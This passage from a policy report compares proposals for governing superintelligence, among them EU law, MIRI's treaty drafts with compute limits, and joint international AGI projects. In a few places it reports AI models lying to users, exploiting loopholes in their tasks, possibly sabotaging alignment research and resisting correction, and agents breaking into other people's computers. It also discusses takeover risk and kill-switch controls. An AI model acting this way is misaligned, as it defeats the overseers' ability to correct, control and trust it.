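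The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. It left the duties for the largest general-purpose models in place. It also put the AI Office, rather than 27 national authorities, in charge of most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

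These powers are considerable on paper, and they reach American companies that sell in Europe. But the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. If a developer trained a superintelligent system in Texas and used it only for its own research, the AI Office would have little authority over it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover that case, so the two laws would complement each other.

### The network of safety and security institutes

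In 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes to develop common tests. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the Trump administration had already dropped from the American institute's name.

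The members' joint tests show how much groundwork remains. In the first, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in set-up could change the scores. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and found that their safeguards tended to be weaker outside English. In 2025 the members tested whether AI agents leaked private data, helped with fraud or could carry out cyber attacks. Regulators need this work to enforce a threshold, because developers will contest any score that another laboratory cannot reproduce.

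The network has no binding powers. Most of its members are research and testing bodies that cannot block a release, and companies have generally given them access to unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The exception is the European Union, whose representative, the AI Office, is also a regulator. If the other members' governments passed laws like the EU's, the network could function like the Basel Committee.

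### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty is already meant to join national AI laws together. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. Signatories include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Britain and the EU.

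Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt rules on transparency, accountability, discrimination and privacy, give people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected a way to complain, and have developers or users assess risks and keep records. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party chooses how to meet these obligations in its own law and appoints an independent body to oversee compliance. The parties meet to discuss progress, but they face no court or penalty if they fall short.

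The convention's obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, a government can apply the obligations directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", a compromise that helped bring in the United States. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems that are not yet ready for use.

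The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025, more than a year after the first signatures, no signatory had ratified it. Even in force, it would do little about superintelligence, because it is designed to stop abuses such as biased policing and largely does not regulate the training of dangerous models.

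### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

None of these laws limits how capable a model may become. OpenAI proposed such a limit on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people.

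*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes two proposed principles for shared standards. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The second would require developers to demonstrate that their safeguards are good enough before passing the next capability threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows, and as people become more capable.

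Altman and Brockman argue that alignment alone would not be enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If a system designs a power grid that no engineer can follow, people can accept or reject the design but can't really supervise it, even if the system is aligned. A limit on AI capability, set relative to human ability, would keep AI within a range that people can check, and would rise as their tools for checking improve. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to commit to the same.

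Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the second principle, which would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders put it on the government. But Downes is right that if supporters of a limit can loosen it, someone else needs to decide when that happens. A company that has spent billions on its next model will tend to find its own safeguards convincing. Measuring the gap between AI and people is also difficult, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may face antitrust challenges.

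A national regulator could settle who decides, and OpenAI seems open to that. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks governments to develop common measures of progress and to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". It also says that developers should prioritize meeting those bars over increasing capabilities. A licensing law that included OpenAI's thresholds would be far stronger than either bill in Congress.

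### Developers and states outside the law

A national law binds only those its courts can reach, but supporters argue that this covers most of what matters in regulating companies. A developer that wants to leave the United States has to find another country with enough chips, electricity and engineers, and it will still want American and European customers. Regulators can require a licence to serve those customers, as they do for foreign airlines.

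This works less well against a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. The FRONTIER Act covers foreign companies that do business in the United States, and the Secretary could issue an order to one, but nobody could enforce it in Beijing or recall copies already downloaded.

Governments have also largely exempted themselves from their own rules. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's convention also has exemptions for defence and security. A state that built superintelligence in a secret military project might not break any of these rules.

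China is the hardest case. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public chatbots that could influence opinion. China and the United States could in principle adopt the same tests for dangerous abilities and each enforce them at home. But neither could inspect the other's laboratories, so each would have to trust the other's results while suspecting it of racing ahead. In banking, a country with lax rules usually suffers first when its banks fail, which gives it a reason to tighten them. But a country with lax rules on superintelligence might build it first, and if it lost control, people everywhere would bear the consequences.

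## The case for a treaty agency that prohibits superintelligence

If one country's mistake with superintelligence could kill people everywhere, good laws in most countries are not enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and the campaign group ControlAI therefore want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide and check for violations. MIRI has published two drafts of such a ban, including voting rules, compute limits and inspection rights.

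### Why no state would gain

Nobody can read a model's weights well enough to explain a particular choice, or edit them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to stop both. People can recover from such failures because today's models cannot overpower anyone. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could prevent people from correcting it, so its developer might get only one attempt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposal calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

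*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that a government could not wield a superintelligent system as it wields a nuclear weapon, because the system would pursue its own objectives. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, concludes that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. Even if one scientist worked out how to control such a system, a competitor could still build one without using the solution.

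ControlAI also doubts that companies will restrain themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. OpenAI had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities in one of its models.

Some simple arithmetic shows what the case for a halt depends on. Count a halt that everyone observes as zero. Let W be what a state would gain by winning the race with a system it controls, L what it would lose if the system escaped control, and p the probability of that loss. Racing then beats the halt only if:

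(1 − p) × W > p × L

If p, the chance that superintelligence kills the whole population, is 10%, building it makes sense only if the benefit of winning is more than a ninth as large as the harm of those deaths. Few leaders would claim that it is. If p is 0.1%, the threshold falls to 1/999, and some leaders would accept that risk. A leader who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway may also prefer to build it first, since the country faces the danger either way. So even leaders who fear superintelligence will stop only if they can see that their rivals have stopped too.

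Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. Most respondents gave lower odds. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be intolerable in any other field, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

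### Who would run the ban

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It would found an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs:

- The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, sets general policy, adopts the budget and elects most of the Executive Council.
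- The Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten that the Conference elects for two years. It appoints the agency's Director-General, approves inspections of suspected sites and decides on technical changes to the rules.
- The Technical Secretariat, under the Director-General, tracks chips, reviews training runs, classifies research and proposes changes to the limits.

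The permanent members would have no veto on the Council. Eight votes out of fifteen could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre, which neither government is likely to accept.

Scher and colleagues' agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025, gives the United States and China far more control. Its Executive Council starts with only those two members, and nothing passes unless both agree. A Coalition Technical Body does the work of the Secretariat, and there is no assembly of all members.

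| | Draft treaty | Agreement by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states | The United States and China, which can add others |
| Most Council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Eight votes | Both powers must agree |
| Say of other members | One vote each in the Conference | Recommendations, and debates by invitation |
| Who pays | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
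| Amending the main text | Every member must accept | Council consensus |

The proposal uses this core because no other combination would gain much time. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. Other states would have a strong reason to join, because only members could buy AI chips in the ordinary way or run large clusters of them. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

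Requiring consensus would let either power block an inspection on its own territory. The agreement partly makes up for this by giving both powers everything the Technical Body learns and by leaving their intelligence services free to investigate.

### What training would remain legal

Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the drafts set limits well below that level and presume that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

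| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Either kind of training | From 10²² FLOP up to those limits | Needs approval and may be monitored |
| Either kind of training | Less than 10²² FLOP | Free |

The lower limit on further training stops developers from getting around the ban by improving existing models. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and people could keep running them. The technical staff of either body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, subject to the Council's control.

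The ban would begin at a hundredth of the compute that brings a model under the FRONTIER Act. Other plans for a halt are less strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one proposal with a ban above 10²⁵ FLOP and two, including Miotti's, with a ban above 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues say they are cautious because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because the same compute produces more capable models every year. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days, but keeping them in place for longer would require the Council's agreement.

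### One training run from application to decision

Suppose that India has joined the agreement and a company in Bangalore wants to train a new translation model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The run is legal but needs approval. The agreement would not allow the company to use the same amount of compute to further train an old open-weight model.

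1. India reports the run to the Technical Body before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the compute. Staff read the data under supervision, and a log records their access.
2. The Technical Body can ask for more documents. It also settles in advance which small changes the company may make during training.
3. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre compare the code with a list of approved techniques. They find a new method that makes training more efficient. It is not on the list, so they ask the company to replace it with an older one.
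4. The company does so. Inspectors from both countries approve the run in writing, and training can begin. If either side had refused, it could not have.
5. On a thousand H100s, a common Nvidia chip, training takes about a day and a half. The Technical Body may watch, request copies of the unfinished model, and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model, and use the results to decide whether the limits are still low enough.

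Under the draft treaty, the company would need only the agency's approval, which would be automatic if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend its review as often as it liked, though India could appeal. Scher and colleagues give their inspectors no deadline, so either Washington or Beijing could delay a foreign competitor by not signing. Their inspectors would also share information about every declared run with both governments, whereas ISIA would keep it confidential unless it found a violation.

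### Registering and moving the chips

These limits would mean little if developers could train in secret, so the agreement also covers hardware. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Under favourable conditions they perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

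10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

Somebody with an unregistered set of 16 chips could reach the level that needs approval within about a week. Reaching the banned level, 10²⁴ FLOP, would take a hundred times as long, about two years, unless they had more chips.

Each member would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and send the Technical Body a register with the location, type, number and connections of the chips. The member would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until the Technical Body certified their destruction.

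Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep running existing models for customers, under monitoring. Smaller collections of chips might have to move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do today. Governments could offer to buy chips or subsidise electricity to make this easier.

The paper projects that clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s will be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100, so it does not expect every member to find everything within the legal deadline. It estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

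Tracking of new chips would start at the factory. A plant that the Technical Body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could cap the world's annual output. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, it would still face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action.

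### Restricted research and the domestic agency

Because better methods would erode a cap on compute, the agreement also restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites or evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
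- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which members monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Applied work such as drug discovery, climate models and medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft treaty also restricts research into any approach to AI beyond machine learning, even those that have not produced anything dangerous.

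Each member would need a new or existing domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them, punish people who broke the rules, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. For example, a chemist who discovered a much better AI training method while designing a drug would need a way to report it without publishing it. International staff could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

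Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They propose copying a 1990s programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that AI researchers who lost their jobs would be less tempted to join a secret project.

The law has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private laboratory. But the courts haven't settled whether this rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for far more people.

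In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the plan with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer. Scher cautioned that these were partial precedents and that listeners shouldn't regard the plan as "super normal".

### Six stages, and the end of the halt

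Scher and colleagues do not expect Washington and Beijing to sign all of this at once. They sketch a possible route in six stages:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries begin to track chips and to share some information.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems and where their data centres are, and they announce large training runs in advance.
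3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check that both sides comply.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on alignment, while governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and dangerous concentrations of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The two drafts differ on whether to start small. The notes to the draft treaty advise against smaller first steps because the situation "is already clearly out-of-hand". Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the agreement, is more patient and considers in *The Closing Window* what governments could do now to keep a later halt possible. Barnett suggests always-on location trackers in new chips and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead. Developers would also have to report incidents and their models' abilities to the government.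 A government that doubts the danger could still find these measures useful against smugglers.

The halt might last for decades. Before lifting it, leaders might want to see a strong field of alignment research with years of successes, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and good controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. They might also want a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The proposal leaves the details open, and its voting rules would let either the United States or China keep the halt in place indefinitely.

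During a halt, alignment researchers would have to build their track record mostly on old or small models, and methods that work on those may fail on a far more capable one. MIRI accepts slower learning because training a stronger model for practice could itself cause the disaster the halt is meant to prevent. But if nobody could ever show that the condition for lifting the halt had been met, the halt would become permanent.

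### The costs

Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose benefits from more capable AI and that industry and financial markets would suffer. If a stronger general model would have found a cure for a common cancer, patients would die waiting for it. The exceptions for medical AI would recover only part of this loss.

Inspectors might leak secrets, because they would see training code and data and some of them would work for a rival power. Under the agreement, they couldn't take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These measures wouldn't stop an inspector who understood an algorithm from remembering it.

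The United States would also give up its lead, which Bessent considers so important in talks with China. The treaty's proponents think this is worth it because racing would be more dangerous. An American who believes that superintelligence would probably remain under control has little reason to agree.

Governments might also abuse their new powers. An authoritarian state could use a register of researchers to watch its critics, or monitor data centres for reasons unrelated to safety. One reply is that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the main argument for prohibition, that nobody can control superintelligence. If that is true, its owners will not be able to use it to dominate everyone else, so the reply can persuade only readers who think that control might succeed.

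Proponents also concede that the political will is missing, although support has grown. Miotti counts Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, among those who called for a prohibition in 2025. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British parliament then asked Andy Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposal, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Several leaders called for restraint in the race at the United Nations that month. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words but asked for practical solutions.

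### Outside objections and the authors' replies

Advocates of national leadership doubt that the United States and China could trust each other enough to stop. Abecassis, another co-author, compares the agreement to a defensive alliance and notes that former enemies have united against an urgent common threat. Barnett adds that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. These precedents show that hostile governments can cooperate, but both nuclear powers kept large arsenals in case the other cheated. A country that stopped work on superintelligence would have no similar protection if a rival continued in secret, so it would need much better inspections.

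Even honest governments might find a halt harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals while the supply of compute keeps growing. The more compute there is, the faster a country that secretly restarts its programme can reach the old frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In one example, cooperation holds only until month 18.9. It lasts until month 25.5 if both sides verifiably do matching safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

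These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they are uncomfortably short for a halt that might need to last decades. Scher and colleagues partly address this with a cap on chip production, which could allow replacements and modest growth without letting stockpiles build up. Restrictions on chip design would also help. They considered destroying the chips, which would give other countries far more warning, but judged the benefits of running existing AI worth the extra risk.

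Critics also doubt that anyone can enforce the research ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concedes that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to work out around half of the innovations behind two leading models. Inspectors could not reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher replies that many ideas fail when developers scale them up, so researchers would eventually need larger and more visible clusters. Prison sentences and social stigma would also drive most people and investors away. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. That would slow progress, though a few talented people working in secret could still make an important discovery.

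Some AI companies hope to shorten any pause by having AI do the alignment research. Supporters of a prohibition answer that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The AI systems doing the research might also be misaligned, and people would struggle to tell good research from sabotage. These are reasons not to rely on automated research, but they don't rule out that it could help during a halt.

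Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, as others would prefer, because the halt has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model and nobody can predict which training run will produce one. Barnett argues that acting afterwards would be much harder, because developers keep many copies of a model during training and no government could prove to another that it had deleted them all. Inspectors would then have to watch every cluster able to run the model, and a few chips might be enough.

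The reasoning of Scher and colleagues suggests that it may already be too late for the simplest version of their plan. They wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so their agreement concentrates on new training. Now that AI does a growing share of AI research, a halt would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which they warn is much harder than checking for new training.

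## The case for developing advanced AI in one joint project

A prohibition offers governments little besides safety. Supporters of a joint project instead want several states to build the most capable AI models together, stop everyone else from building similar ones, and share what the models produce.

The main attraction of a joint project is that it would have more time to investigate problems. If one of five rival developers stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result, the other four get ahead. A joint project with no rivals would lose only the three months.

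A joint project could also guard against one government or company gaining too much power. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could turn into a world government. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it finally obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board could become stronger than any state. The argument assumes that alignment works and that progress is very fast, and neither is certain. But if a project could become that powerful, a board that answers to several electorates would be safer than one under a single president or chief executive, because if one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

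### Forethought's design

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) describes how such a project might operate and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The proposed project is based on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network.

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is excluded, although its company TSMC makes most of these chips, because China would be less likely to join a project that Taiwan had helped to found. Other countries could buy in later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but the companies would get no vote. The United States would have a bare majority, enough for everyday decisions,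 but would need other founders to agree to major ones, such as releasing a model.

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved and the training took place under oversight to check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This threshold is ten times the FRONTIER Act's and a thousand times MIRI's. Even at perfect efficiency, 100,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about four months to reach it.

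MacAskill singles out AI research because AI that can do this research might improve faster than anyone can respond. In a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes reserving for the project only large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to develop technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train and sell huge models for forecasting, policy advice or teaching. Supervisors from the project might work inside the companies and test each model periodically during training.

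That line would be hard to draw. Programming is one of the most useful things models do, and a model that can repair a bank's software can probably repair training code too. MacAskill compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work without listing every possible fraud. But courts usually judge fraud after it has happened, while the project would have to judge what a model might do later. MacAskill also admits that customers might retrain a permitted model until it had a forbidden ability.

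The project would hire existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, so that it had a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. This would make AGI arrive sooner. MacAskill accepts the earlier arrival in exchange for more control, but the trade is a good one only if the members do slow down.

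Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founder would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the consent of two thirds, or six of the nine. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing, which is easiest to see with a smaller group. Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any two founders together should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7:

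y = 7 + 3x

It gives each founder one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7, but a single point lies on lines that cross the axis at every possible height. To require six founders, the project replaces the line with a curve that has powers of x up to x⁵, which takes six points to fix. (Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five points give away nothing about the key.)

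This protects stored weights, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might still copy them. The kill switches are meant to deter this, but MacAskill doubts that the US government would accept them. In a milder variant, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

Countries outside the project would also benefit if they trained no model above the threshold without permission and attacked no member. They could buy cheap access to restricted versions of the models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also receive part of the profits. MacAskill reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year, a country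 with 1% of the world's people, such as Turkey, would get:

(5% ÷ 190) + (5% × 1%) ≈ 0.076%, or about $760 million

That is about $9 per person, so access to the models would probably matter more than the money. A country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States might join to split the cost, attract foreign researchers and get priority access to chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold ASML's chip-making machines or to start a rival project. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose their independence if left out.

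### Three alternatives and the author's doubts

MacAskill compares the joint project with the three most likely alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of a joint project | Disadvantages of a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits one country's power; more legitimate; shares benefits; may have a larger lead and so more time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could cause delays or dangerous mistakes; harder to keep secrets |
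| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; more time to deal with misalignment; perhaps better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to achieve; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less easily blocked by a divided Security Council | China is more likely to stay out, raising the risk of a race or conflict; less legitimate |

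MacAskill tentatively prefers the joint project to all three, but worries that such an unusual institution might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies and would concentrate power. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds two newer doubts. AI that improves its own software may speed up less than MacAskill once expected, and companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI failed to notice its agents breaking into other people's computers despite strong commercial reasons to prevent it, which counts against the second doubt.

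### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much stricter project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train advanced models. They suggested limiting everyone else to 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, and lowering that limit as training became more efficient. Governments would order cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, to block larger runs. Miotti now campaigns for a prohibition.

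MAGIC would begin with the largest models available and try to match their abilities using designs that people can understand and keep within known bounds. It would build a more capable system only after proving the new design safe. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific tools, such as those for medical research. Their results would cost almost nothing to copy and could go to every member.

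The laboratory would have no internet connection and might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Staff would undergo background checks and work in separate groups. They would risk prison for revealing secrets and could not take similar jobs afterwards. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a global cap on compute, so that its researchers would not have to hurry.

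Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer designs may be weaker and that one laboratory may have fewer good ideas than many. They would therefore consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to guard than a single one. Success could also be dangerous, because a technique that gave a small, understandable model the abilities of a large one might make the largest models far more powerful if it leaked. They leave open whether governments would agree to any of this.

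In practice MAGIC is close to a prohibition, because nobody would build superintelligence until MAGIC's researchers had the proof they wanted. Forethought's project would train larger models than the market would produce, and would rely on its members to stop in time.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

Both of these projects concentrate on training. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is too narrow. It estimates that better methods let developers get about ten times more out of the same chips each year, so a cluster a hundredth of the size could do the same work two years later. It also argues that even if every country had equally good AI, those that handed over more of their economies and armies to it would pull ahead, so governments would feel pressure to remove people from decisions.

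The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would gather most frontier chips, including those that run finished models, at a small number of secure sites. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would supervise development there, monitor everything the models did in the outside world, and share the resulting technology among members. The IOCCR itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against cyber attacks and engineered diseases. Later, countries would regain control of more chips for approved uses, with quotas that reflected population and need.

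The IOCCR would start with a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours in the 1950s. A parliament could dismiss the executive, and member states could vote for a pause even if the executive opposed it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that as a last resort a state could bomb them without killing many people. This builds on *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed deterrence by threatened sabotage.

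In response to fears that a joint project would concentrate power, the IOCCR proposal argues that competition would do so anyway, in a few companies or governments that nobody could stop. The off-switch's low threshold of 30% does give small countries real protection. But once hospitals and banks depended on the IOCCR's models, the same 30% could threaten to switch the models off to get their way on another issue. The proposal leaves open a threshold above half, which would make blackmail harder but would also let a majority protect a dangerous project.

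### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

Governments have discussed joint ownership of a dangerous technology before. In early 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. Their answer was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials in charge. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority carry out all the dangerous work itself, which went much further than inspections.

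The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries and plants that could supply a bomb. Countries could operate power stations and do research under licence. An extract in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that ownership would make inspection simpler, because any mine not run by the Authority would be a violation. Inspectors wouldn't have to find out what each mine was for, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

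MAGIC would have the same advantage, since any large training run elsewhere would break the rules. Forethought's narrower monopoly would lose some of that advantage, because companies could train large models for permitted purposes and supervisors would again have to work out what each run was for.

The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed. The United States would reveal its secrets in stages and could keep making bombs at first. The officials who reviewed the report estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

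Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, changed it to let private companies keep much of the mining. He also added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would also have to let inspectors survey its resources before the Americans gave up much. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw.

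Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. According to OSTI's *International control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, Gromyko later said that the Soviet Union could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

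The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Better terms might not have helped, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Americans were hardly more sincere, as Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda.

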